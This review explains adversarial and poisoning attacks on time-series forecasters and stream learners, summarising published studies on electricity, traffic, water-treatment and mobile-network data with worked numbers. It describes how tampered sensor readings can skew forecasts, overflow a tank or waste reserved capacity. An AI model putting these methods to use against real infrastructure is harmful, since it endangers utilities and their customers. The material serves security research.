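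The attacker is most constrained when the forecaster's only output is its regular hourly forecast. She gets one forecast per hour, and she has to actually change the data for every trial. She can't compare forecasts from two versions of the same hour's data, so she can't easily separate the effect of her change from the effect of the new reading.

This arithmetic assumes that the attacker can change the whole window. If she can change only the newest reading of a single-channel series, she needs just two queries to find the better direction, one with the reading raised by ε and one with it lowered by ε, so four queries an hour are more than enough.

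## Changing only the newest value: overlapping windows and a past that cannot be rewritten

An attacker who taps a meter's connection can alter only the reading passing through at that moment, because the utility already has the previous 95. The altered reading stays in the forecaster's window for four days, moving back one place each hour. If she alters every new reading, she will have altered the whole window after L steps, where L is the window's length, and her only remaining limit is that she cannot revise the changes she has already made.

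How much the windows overlap also depends on how often the operator forecasts. A utility that reads 96 hourly values for each forecast uses each reading in 96 windows if it forecasts every hour, but in only four if it forecasts once a day. If it forecasts every four days, the windows don't overlap, and an attacker can plan for each one separately. Benchmark studies usually move the window one step at a time, which gives the most overlap.

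### A forecaster with three weights

Take a forecaster that reads three values and predicts one step ahead:

ŷ(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) − 0.3·x(t−1) + 0.1·x(t−2)

The attacker may change each reading by up to ε = 0.1 and wants the forecasts to be as high as possible. If she raises only one reading by 0.1, the next forecast rises by 0.08. The one after it falls by 0.03, because the altered reading has moved to a position in the window that has a negative weight, and the one after that rises by 0.01.

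An attack that treats each window separately does much better in theory. In every window it raises the newest value, lowers the middle one and raises the oldest, so every forecast rises by 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.12. But this requires the same reading to be 0.1 too high at one o'clock, 0.1 too low at two and 0.1 too high again at three, which is impossible in a real stream because a meter sends each reading only once.

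Overlap consistency allows one change per reading. If p(t) is the change to the reading at time t, the forecast made at time t shifts by

s(t) = 0.8·p(t) − 0.3·p(t−1) + 0.1·p(t−2)

Each change p(t) affects three forecasts, once with each weight, so it contributes (0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1)·p(t) = 0.6·p(t) in total. No change exceeds 0.1, so the long-run average shift cannot exceed 0.06, half of what rewriting each window separately appears to achieve.

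| Changes to the readings | Shift in forecasts 1 to 5 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| One reading raised by 0.1 | 0.08, −0.03, 0.01, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Every reading raised by 0.1 | 0.08, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Readings raised and lowered by 0.1 in turn | 0.08, −0.11, 0.12, −0.12, 0.12 | 0 |
| Each window rewritten separately | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.12 |

Alternating changes produce shifts of 0.12, but in alternating directions. Such shifts are useless to an attacker who wants a utility to buy too much power every day, though they may suit one who only wants the forecasts to be wrong.

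Consistency also doesn't weaken the attack if the attacker cares about only one forecast, such as the one that sets tomorrow's market bid. She raises one reading, lowers the next and raises the one after that, and the target forecast goes up by the full 0.12. The two forecasts before it shift by 0.08 and −0.11, and the two after it by −0.04 and 0.01.

### Living with earlier changes

In this example, an online attacker can reach the 0.06 limit without foresight. The newest value has a positive weight, so a greedy attacker raises every reading by 0.1, which is also the best long-run plan.

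With weights of 0.3, −0.8 and 0.1, the greedy strategy backfires. The attacker still raises every reading, because that raises the current forecast. Compared with no attack, the first forecast is 0.03 higher, but the second is 0.05 lower and every later one is 0.04 lower. Lowering every reading would work better, because it would reduce the first forecast by 0.03 but raise the second by 0.05 and every later one by 0.04.

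Chen and Zhu saw a more extreme version of this in a simulation. Their attacker alters the quantity itself, so each change also affects later true values. The series swings around zero, and the attacker wants forecasts that swing half as far. They score each attack by its squared distance from the target forecasts plus a penalty for the size of the changes, so lower is better. Over 50 runs, the average score was 133.9 with no attack, 11.5 for an attacker who planned ahead and 1,492 for a greedy one. The forecaster gives its newest value a weight of 0.41 and the value two steps older a weight of −0.68. A greedy attacker has to offset her earlier changes through the newest value, which has less influence than the older one, so her corrections tend to grow, which is probably why the greedy attack diverged. A fixed limit on the change to each reading would have stopped the growth, but it would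 not have made the attack work.

### Consistent plans that use the future

An attack can satisfy overlap consistency and still depend on data that don't exist yet, because the constraint limits how the attacker can change the data, not what she knows when she chooses the change.

| | Uses only data seen so far | Uses later data |
|---|---|---|
| One change per reading | Online attack | Consistent offline attack |
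| New changes in each window | Liu and colleagues' attack on language-model forecasters | FGSM, BIM or PGD run window by window against the true outcomes |

Liu and colleagues' attack needs no future values, but it rewrites the whole window. By contrast, a tampered meter could deliver a consistent offline attack one value at a time, but the attacker would have to compute the changes beforehand from readings the meter had not yet taken.

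An attacker who changes each reading once, as it arrives, satisfies overlap consistency automatically, because every later window contains the same altered value. She can give one time step different values in different windows only if she has access somewhere other than the meter. An intruder in the operator's database can edit the stored values before each forecast. If the operator sends the full window to an outside forecasting service with every request, someone who intercepts the requests can alter each copy differently. Su and colleagues point out that repeated changes to the same time step are easy to detect, but detection requires comparing the copies, which an operator cannot do if it logs only the latest version of its data.

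Attackers also differ in whether they see the newest value before they change it. Someone on the meter's connection does, because she receives the reading before she passes it on. Someone who switches on a heater or plays a sound near a microphone has to act before the sensor measures the value. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which includes speech systems among its targets, deals with this harder case. Its attacker can observe only past data points and change only points it has not yet observed. Waiting gives it more information about the input but leaves less of the input to change. The attack uses reinforcement learning to keep updating its plan as data come in.

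### Adding up gradients across windows

The most direct test of consistent changes on deep forecasters is the February 2026 paper by Su and colleagues. They define a temporally unified perturbation as follows. If the reading v(t) is at position l in window n and at position j in window i, then

δ(n, l) = δ(i, j) = p(t), with |p(t)| ≤ ε·|v(t)|

Here δ is the change to each window. If a time step has several channels, each channel has its own change and limit. Under the rule, the change at position l + 1 of one window equals the change at position l of the next.

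The best p(t) is the one that most increases the total error of all the forecasts it affects. It is hard to find directly because those forecasts also depend on changes to other readings. Su and colleagues first describe a simple method that chooses each p(t) as if the other readings were unaltered. It needs about L gradient computations per window.

Their main method avoids both problems. It starts with no changes and repeats four steps:

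1. Apply the current changes to the whole series and cut it into windows.
2. Compute the gradient of the forecast error for each window. One computation gives an entry for all 96 values.
3. For each reading, add up its entries from every window that contains it.
4. Move the change to that reading a small step in the direction of the sum's sign, and cut it back if it exceeds the budget.

In symbols, the accumulated gradient for the reading at time t is

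g(t) = Σ ∂J( f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ ) / ∂v(t), summed over all windows i that contain v(t)

The full version, MI-TGAM, adds momentum, which means that each step also takes account of the gradients from earlier rounds. Su and colleagues run ten rounds, with a step of 1 per cent of the reading and a budget of 10 per cent. (Their formula multiplies the step by the reading itself. For a negative reading that would reverse the direction, so they presumably mean its absolute value.)

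For the forecaster with weights 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1 and an attacker who wants higher forecasts, the accumulated gradient for every reading is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. Because the gradient is positive, the method raises every reading by 0.1, which raises each forecast by the limit of 0.06.

Su and colleagues tested the method on ETTh1, an electricity-consumption record, and Traffic, a record of road occupancy. They trained four types of forecaster on each: FreTS, built from simple fully connected layers; SegRNN, a recurrent network; TimesNet, a convolutional network; and iTransformer, a transformer. Both L and H were 96. The attack changed the final 20 per cent of each record.

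The researchers compared their method with eight existing attacks, all of which treat windows separately. These attacks can change the same reading differently in overlapping windows, so the researchers picked one of the changes to each reading at random. MI-FGSM, which is BIM with momentum, is the most similar to their own method. The table gives the average increase in squared error. In the transfer columns, the attacker computes the changes on one of the other three models.

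| Data | MI-TGAM, white-box | MI-FGSM, white-box | MI-TGAM, transfer | MI-FGSM, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 10.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Electricity | 25.7% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Traffic | 9.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

iTransformer's error rose by 55.6 per cent, which raised the electricity average considerably. The increases for the other three models were between 14.8 and 24.2 per cent. On Traffic, MI-TGAM raised SegRNN's error by only 4 per cent when it used SegRNN's own gradients, and changes computed on any of the other models slightly improved SegRNN's forecasts.

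Random selection is a weak way to make an attack consistent, so comparing against it makes the new method look better than it should. In the three-weight example, an attack on separate windows raises a reading in two of its three windows and lowers it in the other. Random selection therefore raises two thirds of the readings and lowers a third, so the average change is 0.033 and the average forecast rises by only 0.02. Keeping the change computed when each reading was newest would have raised the forecast by 0.06, the most that consistent changes can achieve. That would have been a more useful comparison, because an online attacker also has to choose each change when the reading is newest.

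Su and colleagues observe that MI-TGAM's changes look smoother than those of the other attacks and would be harder to notice. Some of the other attacks' roughness must come from the random selection, which places changes from unrelated windows side by side. On Traffic, MI-TGAM produced similar changes whichever of the four models it used, while MI-FGSM's changes differed widely from model to model. This supports Su and colleagues' explanation of why MI-TGAM transfers better. Adding up gradients from many windows seems to average out the quirks of a single model.

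In a further test on ETT with SegRNN, one round of MI-TGAM did nearly as much damage as ten or fifteen, so most of the benefit comes from adding up the gradients and little from refining the changes afterwards. All the attacks also became weaker as the window grew from 48 to 120 values. By contrast, when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attacked pretrained forecasters with PGD, longer windows made the damage much worse. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models differ, but the attacks also worked under different constraints. The PGD attack could choose new changes for every input, so a longer window gave it more values to set freely. Under overlap consistency, a longer window also means that each change has to work for more forecasts.

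*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) used a similar method earlier. It builds a wrapper around a detector that reads short windows. The wrapper cuts a long input into overlapping windows, runs the detector on each and combines the results, so the attacker can compute one gradient for the entire input. The detector also predicts the altered value, so the change has to look plausible given the readings around it as well as distort what comes later. The same difficulty would apply to attacks on a forecaster with an alarm on its errors.

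The same kind of attack works on at least one classifier. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), the classifier reads a sliding window of signals from beam-loss monitors at a particle accelerator to recognise how a crystal is aligned with the beam. The researchers computed one shared change for 16 neighbouring windows, which flipped their predictions from the correct class, "channeling", to "partial well". They tested only one recorded trace and call the result a proof of concept.

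### How far ahead the method looks

Su and colleagues base their rule on the fact that the past cannot be changed, and their attack follows this constraint when it alters the data. But it needs future data to choose the alterations. The last window it uses to choose the change to the reading at time t ends at t + 95, and the error for that window depends on the true, unaltered outcomes up to t + 191. On hourly data, the attacker needs almost eight days of future readings to choose one change. The ten rounds extend this further, in principle to about six weeks, because each round uses changes to later readings that depend on still later data.

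The approach is further from streaming than it sounds in part of the paper's description. For the simple method, Su and colleagues note that an attacker can store earlier changes and compute only one new change when the next window arrives. This keeps the earlier changes fixed, but the new change still depends on a sum over windows that have not yet arrived.

An online attacker cannot compute that sum directly, because when a reading arrives, only one existing window contains it, the one in which it is the newest value. With one window, the sum is just an ordinary gradient, and computing even that requires a substitute for the unknown outcome. To regain the benefit of summing, the attacker would have to predict the next 95 windows and add up their gradients. This is easy if the forecaster is linear and the attacker wants higher forecasts, because the gradients don't depend on the data. For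 a deep network, it depends on how well the attacker can predict the series.

The results are therefore for a consistent offline attack, and they don't show how much damage someone could do on a live stream.

### What consistency costs the attacker

Most of Su and colleagues' experiments compare consistent attacks with one another. In one experiment, however, they dropped the consistency rule and let each window have its own changes, which directly measures how much the rule matters. They ran this experiment on the Traffic dataset and computed the attacks on TimesNet. The table shows how much each attack raised TimesNet's squared error.

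| Attack | New changes in each window | One change per reading |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| ADJM | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| MI-TGAM | | 15.5% |

With the same budget, the most damaging attack on separate windows increased the error almost seven times as much as the most damaging consistent attack. The attack on separate windows was ADJM, which was designed for wind-power forecasts and decides for each window whether to push the forecast up or down. When changes had to be consistent across windows, ADJM did the least damage of these attacks. This makes sense if it tries to push neighbouring forecasts in opposite directions, since that requires opposite changes to the same readings.

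Being able to rewrite each window separately is especially valuable to an attacker who knows the true outcomes. Suppose the three-weight forecaster is normally wrong by 0.2, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. This attacker can always push the forecast further in the direction in which it is already wrong. Her shift of 0.12 raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.32², or about 0.102, an increase of 0.062. Alternating changes also shift the forecast by 0.12, but if their direction is unrelated to the forecaster's errors, they reduce the error about as often as they increase it. The average squared error then rises by only 0.12², or about 0.014. A consistent attacker who knows the outcomes can do somewhat better by choosing changes that increase the error in most of the windows they affect.

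These results come from one model on one data set, and MI-TGAM may not find the best consistent changes, so the rule may weaken attacks less than the table suggests. Even so, a published error increase of 80 or 100 per cent from an attack on separate windows is poor evidence of how much error a tampered sensor could cause.

The attacks on separate windows also transferred poorly between models. FGSM's changes raised TimesNet's error by 85.9 per cent but the other three models' error by an average of only 0.2 per cent. MI-TGAM raised their error by 0.9 per cent, which would still hardly matter to an operator. FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM gave identical results throughout the Traffic experiments. This would happen if the gradients kept the same signs over all ten rounds, which would mean the forecasters behaved much like linear models within this budget.

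### When a change outlasts its window

If the model and its settings are fixed, an altered reading stops affecting new forecasts after L steps. With L = H = 96 and hourly readings, the last affected forecast is made 95 hours after the reading and covers the next 96 hours, so the reading's direct influence ends after about eight days. But many systems also use recent data to update the model or its settings, and an altered reading can then affect forecasts long after it leaves the window.

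Scaling is the simplest case. Suppose an operator scales its inputs by the lowest and highest values of the past 720 hours, which are 60 and 140. The attacker raises the peak reading from 140 to 150, which is within a 10 per cent budget. A reading of 100 now enters the network as 0.44 instead of 0.5, and inputs stay distorted for a month, until the altered peak leaves the 720-hour record. An operator who scales by the mean is much less exposed, because the same change moves the mean of 720 readings by only 0.014.

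Recalibration can remove the limit that overlap consistency imposes. Suppose the earlier forecaster, with weights 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, is right on average. The attacker raises every reading by 0.1, which raises the forecasts by 0.06. The utility's own records are also 0.1 too high, so measured against them the forecasts look 0.04 too low. If the utility corrects for this by adding the past month's average error, its forecasts end up 0.10 too high, which matches the falsified records and exceeds the 0.06 limit. After the attacker stops, the correction fades only as the falsified month drops out of the average.

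Prediction ranges and alarm thresholds have the same weakness if the operator sets them from recent errors. Suppose a model forecasts one step ahead from the last 96 values. An altered reading is then an input to 96 forecasts, and the operator checks one other forecast against it. A single change can therefore affect 97 of the last 200 errors, although it may affect many of them only slightly. If the errors grow, the thresholds rise with them, and the attacker can make the next change larger before it triggers an alarm.

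Retraining has the widest effects because it alters the model itself. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), a study of attack detectors that retrain on their own data, notes that the same value serves as an input for some predictions and as the target for others, which magnifies a single change. For a forecaster with L = H = 96, one reading can appear in 192 training pairs, 96 times in the input and 96 times in the target. If the operator refits the model every week on the last 720 hours, a reading can affect the model for up to 37 days, because it stays in the training data for 30 days and the last model trained on it can stay in use for up to seven more. If each refit starts from the previous weights, the effect has no fixed end.

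An attacker who can influence training needs a different kind of plan. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a learner that updates its model after every data point:

θ(t+1) = f( θ(t), a(t) )

Here θ is the model, f is the learner's update rule and a(t) is the data point after the attacker has changed it. The attacker knows the update rule and sees each point before it reaches the learner, but doesn't know later points in advance. Each change affects the next model and, through it, every model after that.

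In the simplest experiment, the learner estimates the centres of two groups of numbers, at −1 and +1. It starts from −2 and +2 and moves its estimates towards each new number by at most 1 per cent of the distance. The attacker wants the estimates to settle at −3 and +3. At each step she incurs a penalty for how far they are from her targets and for how much she changed the data, with later penalties counting slightly less. Over 500 steps, the total penalty was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 for a greedy attacker. It was 1,265 for a planning attacker, who used the data seen so far to simulate 100 steps ahead and replanned after each step, and 1,256 for a clairvoyant attacker.

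The greedy attacker failed because a single change has little immediate effect on the estimates, so large changes never seemed worthwhile. The planner made large changes early, then needed only small ones to hold the estimates in place. On ten real data sets, greedy attacks again did little better than no attack. The data in these experiments were independent random draws, and the learners sorted points into groups or classes. A retrained forecaster would be harder to plan against, because its readings depend on one another and each one enters many windows and training pairs.

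In *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023), the attacker faces the same planning problem. She has to predict both the coming data and the state of the model, including the effect of her own earlier changes. Even in a simple model, accuracy dropped sharply once the attack exceeded a critical strength. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018), attacks designed for a stream did significantly better than attacks that ignored the order of the data. On some data sets, the best points to alter were concentrated at the beginning. However, according to Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, the attacker in that study knows all the future inputs.

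Kravchik and colleagues ran experiments closer to a real stream. Their attacker controls a sensor in a water-treatment plant and wants to report a low water level when the tank is full, so that it overflows. A neural network checks the readings and would normally raise an alarm. The operator retrains it only on recent data that raised no alarm, so the attacker has to change the readings gradually and let retraining adapt the detector to each stage. This worked for most of the attacks they tried. Longer windows generally meant the attacker had to feed in more false data, and a stricter alarm threshold made some attacks fail.

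## Attacking without knowing the future

On Monday night, a utility forecasts that a district will use 100 units of power at six the next evening. An attacker with access to the meter's connection can raise that forecast to 105. If the district uses 90 units, she has increased the error from 10 to 15, but if it uses 110, she has reduced the error from 10 to 5. She can't tell on Monday which will happen. If she sells power and only wants the utility to buy more of it, she doesn't need to know, because she has raised the forecast whatever the district ends up using.

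### The sign of the coming error

Take a forecast one step ahead and an attacker who can change only the newest reading, x. If ŷ is the forecast and y the true outcome, the gradient of the squared error is

∂(ŷ − y)² / ∂x = 2 · (ŷ − y) · ∂ŷ/∂x

The last factor is the forecast's response to the reading, which the attacker can compute from the model or measure with two queries. The outcome appears only in the error, ŷ − y. Since FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, she only needs to know whether the forecast will be too high or too low. When the forecaster predicts H values at once, the gradient is the sum of H such products, and she needs the sign of that sum.

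To push a forecast ŷ up, the attacker needs only its gradient with respect to the input, ∂ŷ/∂x. To bring the forecast to a chosen value v, she replaces the true future value y with v in the loss. She can compute the sign of ŷ − v as soon as the forecaster produces ŷ, so she knows whether to push the forecast up or down.

An attacker can usually fool an image classifier without knowing the correct label, because a good classifier is usually right and she can use its own answer instead. If she uses a forecaster's own forecast in place of the true future value, the error and its gradient are both zero, so she can't tell which way to change the input. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their attack on language-model forecasters by using random noise as the target. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) notes that nobody has the future traffic values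 at run time, and classes practical attacks as mainly grey-box for this reason.

Anand and Pappas describe a "model-free" attack that works without the forecaster but can still depend on the true future. Their formula for how far the attacker can scale a window before the alarm goes off includes the size of the true outcome.

To see what the sign is worth, suppose a forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.004 and a mean absolute error of 0.05, and the attacker can shift each forecast by 0.06. An error of size |e| becomes |e| + 0.06 if she pushes away from the outcome and |e| − 0.06 if she pushes towards it. If she guesses the direction correctly with probability p, whatever the size of the error, the expected squared error is

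0.004 + 0.06² + (2p − 1) · 2 · 0.06 · 0.05 = 0.0076 + 0.006 · (2p − 1)

The table also gives the result for a shift a tenth as large.

| Chance of guessing the direction | Squared error, shift of 0.06 | Increase | Increase with a shift of 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0040 | 0% | −8% |
| 0.5 | 0.0076 | 90% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 0.0100 | 150% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.0136 | 240% | 16% |

With the larger shift, an attacker who guesses the sign at random still nearly doubles the squared error, and one who guesses wrong four times out of five leaves it unchanged on average. With the smaller shift, random guessing barely raises the error, while always knowing the sign raises it about 18 times as much. Knowing the sign therefore matters most when the attacker can make only small shifts.

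The choice of error measure matters too. If an attacker shifts a forecast by 0.06 in a random direction, an error of 0.1 becomes either 0.16 or 0.04, which still averages 0.1. Random shifts therefore leave the mean absolute error unchanged on average wherever the original error is larger than the shift, while an attacker who knows the sign of the error adds 0.06 every time.

In practice, the attacker will often guess large errors better than small ones, which helps her. Suppose half the errors are 0.089 and half are 0.011, which gives the same two averages as before. If she is right 90 per cent of the time on large errors and 50 per cent on small ones, her overall success rate is still 70 per cent, but the squared error is about 0.0119 instead of 0.0100.

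If a forecaster made full use of its data, an attacker with the same data could not predict the sign of its errors better than chance. She would need extra data or a pattern that the forecaster misses. Real forecasters fall short of this standard. For example, one might forecast too low every Monday morning or not use a weather report that the attacker has.

She could also build her own forecaster and assume that the truth lies on the same side of the utility's forecast as her own. If the two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are independent and normally distributed, she picks the right side 75 per cent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for two models trained on the same series, she is right only 57 per cent of the time. Even a very accurate forecaster helps her little if it makes the same mistakes as the utility's.

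### Acting before the data arrive

The study of attacks on streaming inputs goes back to *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, in which Gong, Li and colleagues write the attacker's limits as a formula:

r(t) = g( x(1), …, x(t−d−1) )

Here r(t) is the change at time t, g is the attacker's rule, and d is the time she takes to process the data and produce the change.

Gong and colleagues tested the idea on a network that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop", in one-second recordings. The attacker plays five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, while someone is speaking, and chooses only when to play them. The researchers first ran an evolutionary search on complete recordings to find damaging times for the bursts. They then trained a second network to predict those times from the part of the recording heard so far. This network updates its prediction every hundredth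 of a second and plays a burst at the predicted time.

With the loudest noise, the real-time attack changed the recognised command in 43.5 per cent of recordings, compared with 90.5 per cent for the search on complete recordings. Most of this gap seems to arise because the network had not learned to imitate the search well, rather than because it lacked future data. The real-time attack missed the search's burst times by 0.1135 seconds on average, and the network's predictions were still off by 0.1091 seconds when it was given the complete recording. The search was hard to imitate partly because it gave different answers on different runs.

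The recogniser also makes only one decision, at the end of the recording, whereas a forecaster makes a new forecast at every step, so an attacker has to weigh disrupting the current forecast against disrupting later ones.

### Filling in the future inputs

Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, extended the problem to models that produce an output at every step. Their attacker chooses a target for each output. If ℓ(i) is the distance between the model's output at step i and the target for that step, the attacker who changes the reading at time t wants to minimise

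ℓ(t) + [ ℓ(t+1) + … + ℓ(t+K) ]

The attacker can compute the first term from what she has already seen. The terms in brackets depend on inputs that have not arrived, and her change to the current input affects them because a recurrent network carries its hidden state forward. K is the lookahead, the number of future steps she considers. She picked the targets herself, so she has to guess only the future inputs. The four attacks in the study differ in how they fill in those inputs.

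| Attack | What it uses for the future inputs |
|---|---|
| Greedy | Nothing, because it ignores the terms in brackets |
| Random-sample | Inputs drawn at random from earlier data |
| Predictive | Forecasts from a second recurrent network |
| Clairvoyant | The true future inputs |

The predictive attack generates possible continuations of the series and runs a version of PGD over all steps from t to t + K. This produces a planned change for each step, but the attacker applies only the first and plans again when the next reading arrives.

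Joe and colleagues measured success as the share of time steps at which the model gave the attacker's chosen label. At the largest budgets, the predictive attack achieved on average 98 per cent of the clairvoyant attack's success rate and 138 per cent of the greedy attack's. The random-sample attack reached 93 per cent of the predictive attack's performance. So planning ahead, even with random inputs in the wrong order, accounted for roughly three quarters of the predictive attack's advantage over the greedy attack, and predicting the inputs accounted for about a quarter.

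Increasing the lookahead K helped only within the range in which the second network predicts well. Beyond that range, the attacker plans against inaccurate predictions of future inputs, and the attack gets worse.

The attack was fast enough for slow data, but not for camera images. Against a model that estimates a building's electricity use from weather-sensor readings, it needed 0.05 seconds per step to reach 90 per cent of its full performance, and a new reading arrived every 600 seconds. Against a model that steers a car from camera images, it needed 0.25 seconds, which is too long to keep up with images that usually arrive every 0.03 seconds.

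These results are encouraging for an attacker, but they come from tasks quite different from forecasting. Four of the six data sets were for classification, including recognising clothes from columns of pixels and predicting whether a hospital patient would die. The figures of 98 and 138 per cent apply only to these four. For the other two, the building and the car, the model outputs a number, but even the building model estimates electricity use from other measurements rather than forecasting future use.

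The attacker also knew the model's weights. When she knew only the architecture and trained her own copy, her success on the classification tasks fell to an average of 63 per cent of the white-box level. On the steering task, the squared distance from her target rose from 0.30 to 0.47. The greedy attack, using the true weights and a slightly smaller budget, had reached 0.41. A poor copy of the model can therefore weaken an attack more than ignoring the future does.

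In another test, Joe and colleagues mixed 40 per cent random noise into the predicted inputs. On hospital data, the share of steps given the attacker's chosen label fell only from 85 to 80 per cent, still well above the greedy attack's 52 per cent. On a task that identifies people by the way they walk, the share fell from 34 to 25 per cent, below the 28 per cent that the greedy attack achieved without predictions.

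They also tested the goal used for the voice recogniser, where only the last output counts. Their predictive attack achieved 88 to 100 per cent of the clairvoyant attack's success, compared with 24 to 94 per cent for their reimplementation of Gong and colleagues' method. This is consistent with the timing errors in the voice study. Much of the shortfall in Gong and colleagues' method came from imitation, which is faster than running PGD at every step but less precise.

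### A forecaster with a safety margin

Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil (2026), in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, attack an actual forecaster under the limits of streaming data. Their attacker can change only the newest value, can't revise earlier changes and has to estimate the coming outcome. The target is a simplified version of DeepCog, a convolutional network that predicts how much capacity a mobile-phone operator should reserve for a cell, the area that one antenna serves. This version handles each cell separately, takes six values as input and forecasts one step ahead.

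An operator that reserves too much capacity wastes money. If it reserves too little, customers lose service and the operator may owe them compensation. DeepCog's loss function reflects this difference. Let z be the reserved capacity minus the actual traffic, with traffic scaled so that the lowest and highest values in the training data are 0 and 1. With the settings in the study, the loss is

- 1 − 0.1z if z is zero or negative (a service violation)
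- 1 − 10z if z is between 0 and 0.1
- z − 0.1 if z is above 0.1

The ideal forecast is therefore 0.1 above the traffic, where the loss is zero. The forecaster aims high on purpose and almost always succeeds, so the attacker doesn't have to guess whether the forecast will be above the traffic. She does need to know by how much. The next table shows what happens if she can move the forecast by 0.1 in either direction.

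| Margin above traffic | Loss without attack | Loss if she lowers the forecast | Loss if she raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The attacker should lower the forecast when the margin is less than about 0.18 and raise it otherwise. If she overestimates the coming traffic and expects a margin of 0.15 when it will be 0.30, she lowers the forecast and halves the operator's loss.

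### Three evaluations per step

At each step, the attack of Miermont and colleagues works as follows:

1. Estimate the next traffic value with a separate forecasting model.
2. Ask the target for three forecasts: one with the newest reading unchanged, one with it raised by ε and one with it lowered by ε.
3. Compute the loss of each forecast against the estimated traffic.
4. Apply the change with the highest loss, or none if both changes would reduce it.

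The attacker doesn't need gradients or knowledge of the model's internals. If she can't query the target, she can use a surrogate model, though Miermont and colleagues expect that to weaken the attack. Every change she makes is at least ε, except where lowering a reading by that much would take it below the minimum possible traffic.

Miermont and colleagues assume that the attacker can estimate a cell's traffic by intercepting its radio signals. She raises the traffic by using her own devices on the network, and lowers it by disconnecting some that she normally keeps busy. She has to estimate the current reading before its interval ends, so the attack works only if the operator adds up traffic over several minutes. Because she alters real traffic, the operator has to carry whatever she adds. If she keeps adding traffic in the next interval, it uses some of the extra capacity that her attack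 caused the operator to reserve, so less of that capacity is wasted. The measured damage can therefore depend on whether a tester counts her traffic as part of the demand.

The first data set records internet traffic in Milan in late 2013, in ten-minute intervals. Miermont and colleagues used 25 central cells, with three weeks of data for training and three for testing. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) released the second data set in 2024 for a forecasting competition. It has hourly data from 30 base stations, with four weeks for training and one for testing. The researchers trained a separate model for each cell and averaged the results of 25 runs. The results below are for ε = 0.1, which is 10 per cent of peak traffic, and the more accurate of two simulated attackers.

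| | Milan, clean | Milan, attacked | ITU, clean | ITU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Service violations | 2.9% | 10.5% | 2.3% | 4.4% |

On both data sets, the attack did more damage than random changes of the same size. Raising ε increased the damage more than improving the traffic estimates did.

The models had the same clean loss on both data sets, and the attack moved their forecasts by similar amounts, on average 20.8 per cent for Milan and 17.2 per cent for the ITU data. The loss rose more for Milan because many of its forecasts were only just above the traffic, so a small downward shift caused a violation. The ITU forecasts more often had a wide margin. Each violation adds about 1 to the loss, so the additional violations account for roughly 0.08 of the increase for Milan and 0.02 for the ITU data. An operator can't see this difference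 in its average loss before an attack and would have to look at how the margins are distributed.

### Simulated foresight

In these experiments, Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's traffic estimates by adding random noise to the true future values, rather than using a forecasting model. The more accurate attacker had a mean squared error of 0.025 and the less accurate one 0.10. They chose the lower figure to match published results for good traffic forecasters. They describe the simulation as an upper bound for a given level of accuracy, because its errors average out to zero.

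The simulated attacker also has an advantage that no real forecaster could have. Suppose traffic has been steady at 0.3 and suddenly jumps to 0.5 because a football match ends early. Neither DeepCog nor an attacker who forecasts from the same past values could predict the jump. But the simulated estimate is the true value, 0.5, plus noise with a typical size of 0.16 (the square root of 0.025), so it is above 0.4 about three times out of four. The attacker therefore usually gets some warning of the jump.

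As with the sign of the error, the damage depends on how independent the attacker's mistakes are of the target's. In this simulation they are completely independent. A real attacker with the same squared error would probably share many of DeepCog's mistakes and do less damage. But a typical error of 0.16 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, so a real attacker might well forecast more accurately than either simulated one. Miermont and colleagues list a test with a real forecasting model as future work. Until someone runs it, we won't know whether a real attacker could get information as good as that behind the simulated rise from 0.13 to 0.31.

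Miermont and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the next traffic value exactly. On Milan, her attack raised the loss to about 3.1 times its normal level, or roughly 0.40. The more accurate simulated attacker caused about two thirds as much additional loss. The 3.1 figure, which they treat as the maximum, is the maximum only for this attack rule. Their attacker greedily considers one forecast at a time, although each change stays in the window for six, and she can't choose a change smaller than ε. An attacker who also knew the future but planned across all six forecasts might do more damage.

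### After the attack stops

After the attacker's last change, the inputs to the next six forecasts still contain altered values, falling from six values in the first to one in the sixth. In the Milan experiment, most of the damage was to the first forecast. The second was still noticeably affected, and the loss then fell gradually towards its normal level. This is partly because the attacker chose each change only for its effect on the next forecast. Considering several forecasts would probably have spread the damage more evenly, but she would also have had to estimate traffic further ahead.

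Miermont and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on altered readings by training some models only on data from the attack and others on clean data. They then compared the two groups on another two and a half weeks of clean Milan data. The table shows how much higher the average loss was after training on altered data.

| Source of the altered data | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
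| Random directions | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Less accurate attacker | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| More accurate attacker | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

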